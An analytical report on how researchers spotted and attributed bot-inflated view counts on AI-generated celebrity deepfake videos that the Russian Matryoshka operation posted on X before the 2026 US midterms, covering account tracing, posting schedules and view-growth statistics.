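# How researchers detected and attributed the Matryoshka network's inflated view counts in October 2026

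## The October 2026 findings, the operation and the people who track it

In the two months before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI-made video clips on the social network X falsely showed well-known American actors and musicians attacking the Democratic Party. On 16 October the news agency Bloomberg reported that bots (automated accounts) were raising the clips' view counts. It also reported that analysts had tied the clips to Matryoshka, a Russian influence operation, meaning an organised effort to sway opinion abroad while hiding who is behind it.

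Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) excerpts a Bloomberg report that the clips included the faces of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher. The clips began to appear in early September, and some asked viewers to join a campaign under the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. Scores of others falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption. According to *Bloomberg* (2026), an article by the Russian business news site BFM.ru, social media analysts had linked the posts to Matryoshka, an operation backed by the Russian state.

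The fullest retelling of the view-count findings is *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), from the independent Russian outlet Meduza. Posts from the network showed tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of views but almost no likes or reposts. Some gained up to 200,000 views within the first hour and none after that. Meduza credits Bloomberg with this finding but does not say who measured the views or how many posts they examined, so its readers cannot tell whether the pattern held for a handful of clips or for most of them.

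The Insider, an investigative outlet that covers Russia, reported on the campaign a month before Bloomberg, in Russian on 12 September (The Insider's *Бот-сеть «Матрёшка» начала кампанию по вмешательству в выборы в Конгресс* (2026)) and in English on 14 September (The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026)). Both articles drew on material from Antibot4Navalny, a volunteer research project that had given the outlet 16 videos bearing the CNN logo. At least eight posts, with two videos each, appeared on X on 11 and 12 September. It is unclear how far these videos overlap with Bloomberg's. Julia Roberts and the hashtag appear in both accounts, but The Insider's list of names, which ends with "multiple others", does not include De Niro or Cher.

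The Insider has links to the original posts, along with Antibot4Navalny's evidence that the accounts behind them belong to the Matryoshka network. It withheld the links to avoid spreading the fakes. That is defensible, but it means readers have to take the identification on trust.

Bloomberg's report came out eighteen days before the vote. Four days later, on 20 October, videos appeared on X that baselessly accused James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, of sexual assault, and one post passed 1.3 million views. Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University traced the videos to Storm-1516, according to NBC News, as cited by Meduza. Storm-1516 is a Russian operation separate from Matryoshka, and the researchers link it to Russian military intelligence. Both operations were spreading fake videos about Democrats in the same weeks, so their view counts are easy to confuse, but the 1.3 million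 views were for a Storm-1516 post and are not among the inflated Matryoshka counts in Bloomberg's report.

### What Matryoshka is

Matryoshka has been active since at least late summer 2023. VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign interference online, dates the earliest post it knows of to 5 September 2023. The post was a fake Fox News report, which the poster asked media outlets to verify. The Finnish company CheckFirst says the operation began no later than August.

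The network's main method was to ask journalists to verify fabricated items. VIGINUM's *Matriochka* (2024) describes a typical round. Two or three accounts, which the agency calls "seeders", published a fabricated item on X within minutes of each other. Some 30 to 45 minutes later, two or three "quoters" began sharing that post in replies to newsrooms, fact-checkers and public figures, asking them to investigate it. The quoters continued for several hours, averaging one reply every 45 seconds. A single round reached between 50 and 150 targets. By June 2024 the agency had counted at least 90 rounds and more than 500 targeted accounts. An account that served as a quoter in one round was almost always a seeder in another, which suggests that the same people controlled both groups. In the terms used for the 2026 clips, both seeders and quoters are posting accounts, as distinct from accounts that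 exist to inflate other accounts' numbers.

The requests also arrived by email. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, an investigation with the organisation Reset Tech and more than 20 fact-checking groups, found over 800 targeted organisations, nearly 2,400 posts on X and more than 200 emails to newsrooms. It also found more than 250 fact-checks and debunks that mentioned the fakes. CheckFirst counts these as a success for the operation because it believes the people behind it wanted to use up journalists' time and reach a wider public through the debunks. VIGINUM thinks the aim was probably to discredit the media and fact-checkers while promoting content that served Russian interests. The two interpretations are compatible, since the same flood of requests would serve either purpose.

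Elections have since become a large part of the operation's work. It ran campaigns around votes in Hungary and Armenia, and in the summer of 2026 it turned to Germany. Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, now think one of the operation's goals is to generate headlines that exaggerate its influence (Maristany de las Casas, 2026, *An old dog with no new tricks*). If they are right, a six-figure view count is useful to the operation even when hardly anyone has watched the video, because a journalist may repeat the figure.

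Three trackers have given the operation three different names. Antibot4Navalny chose "Matryoshka", after the Russian nesting doll, because the bots hide behind one another and the fakes spread in layers across platforms, which makes the source harder to find. CheckFirst chose "Operation Overload" because the flood of requests overloaded fact-checkers. Microsoft calls it Storm-1679, using the numbered "Storm" label it gives to groups it has not yet fully identified. Salon (2024) reported that in September 2024 Microsoft named Storm-1679 and Storm-1516 as the two Russian groups behind a series of fake videos about Kamala Harris.

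These names originally differed in scope. CheckFirst started its investigation after the news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny had published their findings on Matryoshka, and it regarded the activity on X that they had described as "only the tip of the iceberg". Its own name also covered the emails, the Telegram channels and a set of websites. Maristany de las Casas, like most researchers now, uses all three names for the same operation. The earlier difference still matters when comparing figures from 2024, because VIGINUM counted accounts on X while CheckFirst counted organisations.

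### Who tracks it

Antibot4Navalny takes its name from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. The New Arab, which worked with the group's data, describes it as an anonymous volunteer group. Russian-language reports call it "Блокировщик ботов", which Meduza's English text translates as "Bot Blocker". In mid-2024 one of its leaders told the podcast Click Here that the group had been operating since November 2023, although the leader's own research on Russian disinformation began in March 2018. At that time two other people worked on the project full time, and others contributed regularly.

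The group mostly targets accounts rather than individual false stories, reasoning that refuting a falsehood takes far more effort than inventing one. Its leader told Click Here that the work starts with a few accounts that look inauthentic. The researchers look for what these accounts have in common, gather enough evidence to show that they are fake, and publish their findings. They then follow new accounts that join the same "crowd" and record what each one promotes. The team used machine learning to help with this on a large scale until Twitter (now X) ended free access to its API, the interface through which outside software can collect posts in bulk. By 2024 the team was spending most of its time collecting data on the bots' nightly runs, a job it wanted to automate but could not afford to.

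The group's members are anonymous, so nobody can check their credentials. The group also depends on press attention, and its leader said that promoting the findings took up 80 percent of working time. However, two organisations with their own data took up its early work on Matryoshka and extended it. CheckFirst found a larger operation around the one the group had described, and VIGINUM documented the same seeding and quoting across dozens of rounds. VIGINUM also lists the group's own X account among the operation's targets. The group's record makes its identification of the September clips credible, but does not replace seeing the evidence on those particular accounts.

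ISD, by contrast, publishes under its analysts' names, and it collects and sorts the posts from one campaign. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) presents this monitoring as part of its membership of the FIMI-ISAC, a network of organisations that investigate foreign information manipulation. For the German study, ISD identified 269 Matryoshka posts on X from 21 days between 24 June and 1 September 2026. Its analysts categorised them by the election and party attacked, language, news outlet imitated, hour of posting and type of accusation. To see how engagement built up, they tracked the likes on one post over time with Brandwatch, a commercial social media monitoring tool, and compared screenshots of another post's view counter taken a few minutes apart.

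That study came out on 4 September, a week before the earliest CNN-branded posts in The Insider's report. It concerns German state and municipal elections, so it is not direct evidence about the American clips. But it documents a sample of the same operation's posts, on the same platform and from the same summer, with a stated method. The published accounts of Bloomberg's findings give less detail than that about the American clips.

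### What X counts as a view

The disputed figure is the view count that X displays beneath a post, next to a small chart icon. According to X's *About view counts*, it is the total number of times people have viewed the post. Any logged-in user who sees the post adds to the count, wherever it appears on X, including the home feed, search results and profile pages, and whether or not they follow the author. Authors also add to the count when they look at their own posts. X does not count views of posts embedded on other websites.

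Repeat views by one person can also count. X gives the example of someone who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone, which makes two views. The company says only that multiple views "may be counted". It gives no limit and doesn't say whether reloading a post on the same device adds a view. A count of 100,000 could therefore mean that 100,000 people each saw the post once or, if X counts every reload, that 1,000 accounts each loaded it 100 times. A view also doesn't mean that anyone played the video or believed it.

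If X reliably counts only views by logged-in users, as its definition says, then every false view came through an account that could in principle be found. Outsiders would have difficulty finding these accounts because X doesn't publish a list of who viewed a post. They can see only the total, and for protected posts only the author and followers can see even that. Reposts are easier to investigate because researchers can see which accounts reposted something and go through their histories.

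Outside researchers are left with indirect evidence. They can see a post's total views, likes, reposts and replies, along with the posting account's follower count, and can record these numbers repeatedly to track how they change. The earliest readings need some care because a count may take up to a minute to appear after publication. X presumably has far better records, including which accounts loaded a post and when.

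### Four questions inside one claim

Bloomberg's report opens by stating that "Russian disinformation operators are deploying an army of bots to inflate view counts". This claim depends on four separate findings about whose posts these are, whether the views are real, which accounts supplied the false ones, and who directs the operation. Evidence for one finding often has little bearing on the next.

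Researchers can recognise a Matryoshka post by comparing it with earlier ones, without looking at its view count. A suspicious view count does not identify the author, because anybody can buy views, including an influencer or a small business. Not every popular Matryoshka post gets its views from bots. ISD's *Stolen voices* describes one post, a false story about USAID paying for celebrities' trips to Ukraine, that spread widely on X after a well-known conspiracy account shared it and other prominent accounts with no connection to the campaign joined in.

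A case from the 2024 presidential election shows a more practical reason to distinguish those who supplied the views from those who wrote the posts. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined videos about election fraud in Operation Overload's format. None had reached 7,000 views, but some had more than 100 likes and reposts, nearly all apparently from a single bot network that DFRLab identified as Chinese. The accounts that had reposted one of the videos also routinely reposted cryptocurrency content, so the network could be a service for hire, with the Russian operation as one of several customers. It could also have some other connection to the operation, or its owners could have had their own reasons for promoting the videos. Bloomberg's description of the operators themselves deploying the bots is consistent with a service for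 hire, but supporting it requires more evidence than the presence of bots.

It is even harder to tell from activity on X who directs the operation. VIGINUM judged that the posting accounts it studied in 2023 and 2024 might have been bought in batches, or even hijacked, in which case a profile's name and history reveal little about the person using it. Identifying who is in charge takes other evidence, such as payments, documents, technical traces or intelligence. According to Meduza, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, told Politico in the week after Bloomberg's report that a classified US report attributes an online campaign against congressional candidates to Russia. Outside researchers cannot compare the evidence in that US report with their own because it is classified.

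## Recognising posts that belong to the operation

Researchers have to decide which posts belong to Matryoshka before they can determine how many of its views are false. The operation's videos imitate real newsrooms and appear under the names of seemingly unconnected users, so researchers have to collect the posts one by one, with a reason for including each.

### Collecting the posts

Researchers start from material already identified, such as an account from an earlier campaign, a doctored clip or a hashtag. They look for other posts with the same footage, wording or layout, then check what else the accounts behind them have published. That usually yields new hashtags and clips to search for. Antibot4Navalny uses a version of this method that starts with the accounts, following them as they join a known "crowd".

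Software can do much of the searching. In *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova’s elections*, Biro describes how the Romanian outlet Context.ro took hashtags from a DFRLab report on 215 Facebook, TikTok and Instagram accounts and entered them into a program that looks for similar posts. The program found 128 TikTok accounts that had published over 6,000 clips in two months, about a third of which contained false or inflammatory content. Biro says it is unclear whether these accounts are part of Matryoshka. Each result still needs checking because a hashtag search finds everybody who pushes a theme, including other propaganda networks and people who sincerely believe it.

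The monitor also has to save the post quickly, because the evidence disappears from public view if X suspends the account or its owner deletes the post. A good record includes the link, the caption, the video file, the account's profile and the time of capture. *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026), from the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, links to a post of 18 September and to a copy that the Internet Archive stored six days later.

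Links to X posts are worth keeping because a link alone is enough to date a post to the second, even after the post is gone. The long number at the end of the link contains the time of publication. Dropping the last 22 binary digits of that number and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970 (UTC).

### What the posts look like

Maristany de las Casas's German study has the fullest recent description of the operation's posts. A typical post opens with one sentence stating the false claim, followed by the handles of news and fact-checking organisations. One post tagged 16 of them. An ordinary user reporting a story might tag one or two newsrooms, so a long row of tags is a warning sign.

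The caption usually comes with a video or image that copies the look of a real news outlet, including its logo. The German campaign imitated 31 outlets, 20 of them German. It also used doctored newspaper covers and pictures of supposed graffiti. In the spring of 2026, according to The Insider's *Kremlin bot network Matryoshka answers U.S. senators’ appeal to Meta and Google*, fakes about Armenia's election imitated Wired magazine, Canada's CTV News and even VIGINUM.

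Many of the celebrity videos open with a few seconds of real footage from Cameo, a service through which people pay well-known actors and musicians to record personal messages. Many of these recordings are public. The video then switches to stock footage or still images while an AI-generated voice imitating the celebrity delivers the false message. Because the celebrity's face is no longer on screen, the voice doesn't have to match their lips. On 1 September the operation used clips of Sarah Jessica Parker and Mike Tyson in this way under the hashtag #StopMerzToday, aimed at the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

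Fact-checkers can often expose this kind of edit by finding the original video. Lead Stories matched the three clips in the 18 September post to videos on the actors' Cameo pages, partly by their clothes (Rachael Harris wears the same black hat, turtleneck and glasses in both versions). In the altered version, a voice like Harris's promotes a Netflix project that does not seem to exist. The comparison proves that somebody doctored the clip, but not who did it.

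Cameo footage is not unique to Matryoshka either. In 2023 Microsoft found seven videos in which a Russia-aligned group had used personal messages by American actors against Ukraine's president. As The Record's *Russia doctors custom videos by US actors to create anti-Ukraine propaganda* explains, someone had apparently asked the actors to urge "Vladimir" to seek help for substance abuse. Those actors really had spoken about addiction, but with voice cloning, an operation can use a message on any subject, such as a birthday greeting.

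The operation often reuses its own material. ISD found a doctored video of the actor James Marsters that first circulated with the hashtag #NoWeaponsforZelensky and later reappeared with #TimeToDivideGermany. Most of the accusations against German candidates also repeated ones from the Hungarian and Armenian campaigns. A reused clip is better evidence than a similar-looking one because it ties two posts to the same edit, but it doesn't prove that the same people posted both, since anyone can download a public video and repost it.

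Some of the accounts are almost empty. One in the German sample had published a single post, followed one account and had two followers. Others last longer, and one made four quite different accusations in three weeks against the same candidate of Die Linke, a left-wing party. VIGINUM thinks the operation may buy or hijack accounts, so an account with an established profile could still belong to it.

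How a post is spread can matter as much as its content. Antibot4Navalny has described two patterns, which Biro quotes from The Insider. Either one bot posts the clip and another links to it under posts by major media outlets, or one account uploads the clip and dozens of others repost it. The first is the method VIGINUM documented in 2023 and 2024, in which the linking accounts ask journalists to check whether the clip is real. This request is probably the operation's most distinctive habit, because a propagandist who only wanted to be believed would have little reason to draw fact-checkers' attention.

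Careless mistakes are another sign that a post belongs to the operation. ISD found misspelled names, candidates assigned to the wrong party, a caption about one candidate above a video about another, and an odd party abbreviation that suggests translation from Russian.

The format also changes. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, listed QR codes among the operation's techniques before the 2024 US election, supposedly so that readers could "verify" the content. ISD's 2026 description does not include them. Antibot4Navalny noted a full-screen video in the Moldovan campaign where it would have expected a vertical one made for phones. A monitor who requires every feature will miss posts like these, but accepting any single feature will bring in many unrelated posts. Maristany de las Casas recommends combining the indicators rather than treating any one as proof, but does not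 say how many a post needs.

### The German sample

The 269 posts ISD identified appeared on 21 days, averaging about 13 a day, and all concerned Germany's September elections. The largest group, 103 posts, referred to the elections in general and mostly attacked the parties in the federal government. Another 94 were about the state of Saxony-Anhalt, and most of their claims named individual candidates. Smaller numbers concerned Lower Saxony, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern.

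ISD sorted the accusations into five groups: abuse and violence, discrimination and hate crimes, illegal activity and addiction, political misconduct, and other accusations, including some about candidates' health. The posts left out the far-right AfD and the left-wing BSW, both of which want to end EU sanctions against Russia.

Only seven of the 269 posts were in German. Another 20 were in Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, Polish, Dutch or Korean, and nearly all the rest were in English. English is an odd choice for winning votes in Magdeburg, especially in posts carrying a German newspaper's logo. The operation may want international journalists and fact-checkers to notice the posts, or its staff may produce everything in English and rarely adapt it. ISD favours the second explanation, at least in part, and describes limited adaptation to local conditions as a recurring weakness.

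About 40% of the videos seemed to have AI voiceovers, and the analysts recognised none in the rest. The lack of an AI voiceover is therefore little help in judging whether a video belongs to the operation. Having one is also only weak evidence that it does, because cloned voices are now common.

The timing was much more regular. Every post appeared on a weekday between 09:00 and 21:00 Central European Summer Time (CEST), and 61.2% of the posts, or about 165, came between 15:00 and 18:59. They mostly arrived in bursts, about eight minutes apart.

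Maristany de las Casas also gives a median of three hours and nine minutes "between posts on a single day". The figure is hard to reconcile with the bursts if it measures the gap between consecutive posts, but it would make sense as the typical time from a day's first post to its last.

The absence of weekend posts is unlikely to be chance. The ten-week study period had 50 weekdays and 20 weekend days. If the 21 active days had fallen at random, the chance that none fell on a weekend would have been about 1 in 6,000. ISD says earlier campaigns it monitored followed a similar routine, and concludes that the posts come from a coordinated, disciplined workflow. A scheduling program could produce the same pattern, but somebody would have had to set it to skip weekends.

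### The first American posts

Nine days after the Parker and Tyson videos about Merz, Parker's image appeared in a campaign against the Democrats. The Ukrainian site Internetua reported on 11 September that Antibot4Navalny had found four posts on X the day before, containing ten videos in total, all with the CNN logo (*Російські кремлеботи почали кампанію перед виборами у США*, 2026). Some used real Cameo recordings and others used voices resembling celebrities'. The videos urged people not to vote for Democrats and promoted the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. Similar clips were circulating on Bluesky.

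The Insider then reported on Saturday evening on 16 videos in at least eight posts, which used #midterms2026 as well as the earlier hashtag. Most of the videos followed one script, in which a celebrity claims to have learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that they can no longer vote for the party. Some attacked individual candidates, including Roy Cooper, who was running for the Senate in North Carolina.

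The Insider's eight posts, which had two videos each, cannot include all four of Thursday's. Those four contained ten videos, so at least one must have had three or more. The 16 videos therefore cannot simply be treated as the first ten plus six more. Parker, Christopher Lloyd and Julia Roberts appear in both reports, so the network may have reposted the same clips or made several clips of the same people.

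The post of 18 September had three videos with the New York Times logo. A post of 22 September instead used the logos of ABC News, CNN and CBS, according to Lead Stories' *ABC, CNN and CBS Did NOT Report That Fred Durst, Krist Novoselic* (2026). A detection tool gave the video about Durst, the singer of Limp Bizkit, a 97.9% rating for AI-generated speech. The one about Novoselic, of Nirvana, had no voice, only captions over a slideshow. All three videos in the post ended with the same general statement about the midterms. The Durst video also presented earlier appeals by Damon Albarn, the subject of another video in the post, as established news.

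| Report | Posts | Videos | Logos | Date given for the posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internetua, 11 September | 4 | 10 | CNN | Found on Thursday 10 September |
| The Insider, in Russian, 12 September | At least 8 | 16 | CNN | "The last two days" |
| The Insider, in English, 14 September | At least 8 | 16 | CNN | 11 and 12 September |
| Lead Stories, 23 September | 1 | 3 | ABC News, CNN, CBS | 22 September |
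| Lead Stories, 24 September | 1 | 3 | New York Times | 18 September |

The campaign then expanded to much of the ballot. *俄羅斯AI假影片干預美國期中選舉* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, cites Bloomberg's finding that the fakes attacked Democrats in 29 of the 36 races for governor and 20 of the 35 for the Senate. One clip with the CBS News logo falsely claimed that the tax authorities had found eight undeclared properties belonging to Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia.

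The two posts that Lead Stories examined have public links and archived copies, so readers can confirm the logos and captions and compare the actors' clips with the originals on Cameo. The Insider withheld the links to the eight posts in its report, so readers cannot inspect those accounts, look for replies that ask journalists to verify the clips, or work out when the posts appeared. Readers also can't tell whether the two accounts in the Lead Stories reports are on Antibot4Navalny's list.

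On the visible evidence, the 18 September post fits the operation well because it has the campaign's hashtag, a copied logo and doctored Cameo footage. The 22 September post matches less closely because its caption, as quoted by Lead Stories, lacks the hashtag. Neither quoted caption has the long row of tagged newsrooms that ISD found in Germany. Either the American campaign stopped tagging newsrooms, at least in some posts, or other accounts tagged them in replies.

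Anyone with copies of Parker's German and American videos could also check whether both use the same Cameo recording, edited in the same way. A match would tie the first batch of American posts to a campaign ISD had already documented.

### Whether the timing fits

ISD presents the posting schedule mainly as a practical aid that lets monitors with few staff concentrate on the busiest hours. The schedule is less useful as evidence that a particular post belongs to the operation. The window from 09:00 to 21:00 on weekdays covers 60 of the 168 hours in a week, so 36% of posts spread evenly over the week would fall inside it. The busiest period in the German sample, 15:00 to 18:59 CEST, is also 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in New York, when many real Americans are posting about politics.

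According to the links in the two Lead Stories reports, the posts were made at 16:36 CEST on Friday 18 September and 19:49 CEST on Tuesday 22 September. Both times are within ISD's window, and the first is within the busiest hours. Two unrelated posts made at random times would both be in the window about 13% of the time, so the match is only mild support.

A weekend post would be more informative, because ISD found none among 269. The Insider's English article seems to report some, since it dates the eight posts to 11 and 12 September, and 12 September was a Saturday. If those dates are right, the American campaign did not keep to weekdays. The operators may have worked a weekend to launch it, or somebody else may have posted some of the clips.

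But the date may come from the translation. The Russian original, published on the Saturday evening, dates the posts only to "the last two days". That could mean Friday and Saturday, the 48 hours since Thursday evening, or, loosely, Thursday and Friday. Whoever prepared the English version two days later had to turn the phrase into dates and may have counted back from the day of publication. Time zones don't explain the difference, since 21:00 CEST is 22:00 in Moscow and a Friday post inside ISD's window would still fall on Friday there.

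The Insider and Antibot4Navalny both have the post links, which would settle the question in minutes. Until one of them publishes the times, the Saturday date is too uncertain to be evidence against the schedule, and the schedule can't be used to confirm that the first American posts were Matryoshka's.

### Copycats, resharing and circular definitions

Daniel Greenfield, a columnist for the conservative FrontPage Magazine, objected early on that anybody could have made the clips. In *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate*, Greenfield (2026) wrote that they might be Russian, but that voice cloning is so widely available that a teenager with a powerful gaming computer could have produced them. The column is openly partisan, but its point about the technology is correct. A CNN logo, a Cameo clip and a cloned voice are all easy to copy, so none of them shows who made a video.

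The objection is weaker against the evidence from the accounts. Antibot4Navalny identified the September posts as Matryoshka's because of who posted them, and an account's past connection to the network is much harder to fake than a video. A copycat on 10 September would also have had to imitate the German campaign closely, before any press coverage of the American one. By the 18th, several outlets had described the logo, the hashtag and the script, so an imitator could have worked from their descriptions. Later posts therefore need stronger evidence than the first ones did, and the two that readers can inspect are both later posts.

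Besides Antibot4Navalny, Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub analysed the clips, according to Shalev (2026) in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*. Shalev adds that new fakes soon appeared in which Brandy Zadrozny, an MS NOW reporter who had exposed the campaign, seemed to retract the story. This resembles the network's response in April, when it released a wave of fakes about a letter in which two US senators asked Meta and Google to act against Russian interference in Armenia. An imitator could also have made the Zadrozny fakes, but Matryoshka is known to retaliate against its critics.

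Earlier attributions have relied heavily on resemblance. When DFRLab connected videos about election fraud to the operation in November 2024, it noted that the posts "highly resemble" previous ones. It also found that a seemingly Chinese bot network had reposted some of the videos, so a monitor should record separately who uploaded a video and who reposted it.

People with no connection to any network also share the videos. The journalists Oremus and Jiménez describe a report on 135 of the operation's posts, of which 134 drew little attention. The exception was the false story about USAID, which spread widely when Elon Musk reposted it. A study of how far the video spread should include Musk's repost without counting his account as part of the operation.

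X labels an ordinary repost with the name of the original poster, so these are easy to sort. If someone downloads the video and uploads it again, the new post lacks that label, and the monitor has to compare publication times and look at the account's history. A search for the hashtag will also return posts by journalists and fact-checkers who share a clip to debunk it.

Posts from other Russian operations can also get into the set. In October a clip with the ABC News logo falsely claimed that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, had paid for a subscription to an OnlyFans model. Within days Storm-1516 was spreading the sexual assault fakes about him that Meduza describes. Sorting posts by target or topic would mix the two operations together.

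The way posts are selected can also make findings circular. If a monitor counts a post as Matryoshka's only when it imitates a news outlet and tags journalists, every post in the collection will do both, whatever the operation really does. ISD does not state how its analysts chose the 269 posts or how many candidates they rejected, so it is difficult to know which of its findings have this problem. Those about copied logos and tagging probably do, since ISD describes these features as the way to spot a post. The language figures could be affected if the analysts searched mainly for English phrases. The schedule seems less likely to be affected, unless they used it to decide when to look.

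Monitors can avoid the problem by selecting posts using one kind of evidence and studying them for another. For example, they could select posts only by account history and reused footage, then measure the schedule, language and tagging. It would also help to compare these posts with ordinary political posts from the same days that contain video and tag newsrooms, to see how often innocent posts have the same features.

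Antibot4Navalny already mentioned artificial boosting when it described the first American posts, and ISD treats lopsided engagement as typical of the operation. But if an implausible view count helps a monitor attribute a post to Matryoshka, the same count can't then serve as evidence that Matryoshka inflates its views. The monitor therefore has to settle on the list of posts before looking at the counts.

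## Showing that a view count is false

Once monitors have a final list of posts, they can check whether real people account for the views. Outsiders don't have X's own records, so they have to compare the visible figures with what real users normally produce. For Matryoshka, researchers have looked at how fast the views arrive, how many likes and comments come with them, when the likes arrive, and how the same kind of clip does on another platform.

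### How fast the views arrive

According to Meduza, Bloomberg's main finding is that some clips gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then stopped gaining them. Maristany de las Casas shows a similar rise on a post from the German campaign, which went from nine views right after publication to 114,600 a few minutes later. If "a few minutes" means five, the post gained about 23,000 views a minute.

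Posts on X normally gain views quickly at first. For *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan collected 22,144 tweets on one day in January 2023, three weeks after Twitter began showing view counts on every tweet. They checked each tweet's view count 99 times over about half an hour and found that views per second peaked, on average, 72 seconds after posting.

The German post had unusually many views for its age. After half an hour, the median tweet in the 2023 sample had seven views, and about one in 200 had more than 1,000. The most viewed of the 21,685 tweets that stayed online throughout had 43,870. The German post had 2.6 times as many within minutes. A head of state or a pop star could easily get that many, so the comparison suggests a false count only if the account lacks a large following. ISD does not give the follower count of the account that published this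 post.

X's counter can lag by up to a minute, so the post may already have had well over nine views at the time of the first screenshot. The rise would then have been less abrupt than the two screenshots suggest, but the post still reached the same total within minutes of publication.

### What normal growth would look like

The sudden stop in Bloomberg's account is easier to test than the rise, because researchers have measured how long posts usually keep gaining views. The usual measure is the half-life, the time a post takes to collect half of its eventual views. If organic views decay with half-life *h*, the share a post has received by time *t* is:

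1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Pfeffer and colleagues estimated *h* from a second set of about 5,000 tweets. They read the view counts 1,000 times over eleven hours, then once more after 24 hours, and treated the 24-hour figure as the total. The median half-life was 79.5 minutes and the mean was 131.6.

With *h* = 80 minutes, a post should get 1 − 2^(−0.75), or 40.5%, of its views in the first hour. A post with 200,000 views after one hour should therefore finish with about 490,000. Some 119,000 more should arrive in the second hour, so a counter that stays at 200,000 needs an explanation.

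The 80-minute baseline is nearly four years old and comes mostly from tiny posts. There seems to be no newer academic measurement of view half-lives on X, perhaps because the 2023 study relied on free API access that Twitter later ended. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) covers a different platform. Only a quarter of the videos in its sample reached half of their 24-hour views within four hours, and the national averages for reaching that point ranged from 4 to 15 hours. *Attentional DoS* (2026), a study of repeat reposting on X, measures the share of a post's reactions, not views, that arrive in the first hour.

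Because this report has no current figure for X, the table shows how much the answer depends on *h*, starting from 200,000 views after one hour.

| Half-life | Share of views in the first hour | Expected final count | Views due in the second hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 99.0% | 202,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 minutes | 75.0% | 267,000 | 50,000 |
| 80 minutes | 40.5% | 493,000 | 119,000 |
| 132 minutes | 27.0% | 740,000 | 146,000 |
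| 240 minutes | 15.9% | 1,257,000 | 168,000 |

Even if posts on X now fade more than twice as fast as in 2023, the counter should still rise by tens of thousands of views in the second hour. It would be close to its final value after an hour only if the half-life were about nine minutes or less, and even then it would rise by another 2,000, which would show on X's display. X rounds large counts to the nearest hundred (the German post's counter read "114.6K"), so a post can gain at most about 100 views without the displayed count changing.

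The formula is a simplification. With an 80-minute half-life, it implies that a post has 15.9% of its views after 20 minutes and will grow more than sixfold after that. The median tweet in the 2023 data grew only 3.75-fold between about 20 minutes and 24 hours. Real posts get more of their views in the first few minutes than the formula implies, and the rest arrive over a longer period.

Many of the tweets followed a logarithmic curve more closely. A curve of that type that passes through 50% at 79.5 minutes and 100% at 24 hours is:

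ln(1 + 0.203*t*) / ln(1 + 0.203 × 1,440), with *t* in minutes

This formula predicts 3.5-fold growth after the first 20 minutes, close to the measured figure. It puts 45% of the views in the first hour, so 200,000 views at the end of that hour would grow to about 440,000, with roughly 51,000 of the increase coming in the second hour. The two formulas differ in the details, but both predict that the count will more than double within a day.

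Pfeffer and colleagues found that some ordinary tweets reached their maximum view count quickly, and assumed that these tweets had stayed within a small part of the network, with few or no retweets. A post that spreads so little should end up with a small view count. Matryoshka's American posts also levelled off early and had almost no reposts, but they had as many views as popular posts, which is hard to explain innocently.

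The age of the post also matters. Nearly 30% of the tweets that had any views after one day gained none over the next two, so a flat counter on the second day is not unusual. Anyone who first finds a post at that age is too late to use the test.

### Views compared with likes, comments and followers

Another test compares a post's views with the other figures X displays. Maristany de las Casas cites a post with 110,200 views, no comments and 405 likes, or one like for every 272 views. The account that posted it had only two followers.

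ISD calls such ratios disproportionate but does not give a normal ratio for comparison. A low rate of likes is not surprising in itself, since people who scroll past a post still add to its views.

Advertising can produce an even more lopsided ratio. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports on the latest in a series of experiments by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga that buys fake engagement to test how well platforms resist it. In the 2025 round, the researchers also bought fake accounts and used them to run ordinary advertisements on five platforms, including X. The ads got 206,234 views and 200 likes, or one like per 1,031 views, although the researchers had bought only fake comments for them, not fake views or likes. That is almost four times as many views per like as the Matryoshka post's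 272, so the post's ratio does not by itself prove that bots were at work.

The two followers are more informative. They would have had to load the post about 55,000 times each to produce the count on their own, so practically all the views must have come some other way. Real users could have found the post through search, a link or X's recommendations. But recommendations on that scale usually produce some discussion, and this post had none. (An author can limit who may reply, so a monitor should check that setting before reading much into an empty comment section.)

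Inflated posts can also have too few views for their likes. In 2025 ISD found a Matryoshka post on TikTok with nearly ten times more likes than views. That is harder to explain innocently than any ratio on X, because people normally have to see a video before they can like it. A delay in TikTok's view counter might briefly produce the same result. TikTok might also have deleted false views but left the false likes, though in that case somebody would still have inflated the post.

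The fake videos about election fraud that DFRLab examined in 2024 were lopsided in the same direction. One post had 291 likes but no replies or reposts. None of the videos had reached 7,000 views, so this post had at least one like for every 24 views, more than ten times the rate of the German post. A monitor who searched only for posts with many views and few likes would miss both this post and the TikTok one. It is better to look for any mismatch between the figures, whichever one is too high.

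Prices may explain why views are now the inflated figure on X. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 could buy 156,000 fake views there. At that rate, 200,000 views would cost about €13. The price of views on X had fallen since the previous year, while other kinds of manipulation there had become more expensive. Someone who wants a large number under a post for little money would buy views and few likes.

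A normal ratio of likes to views is also limited evidence that the views are real, because buyers in the same market can pay for both and get whatever ratio they want. To compare prices across platforms, the researchers use a basket that includes 100 likes and 1,000 views, or one like for every ten views.

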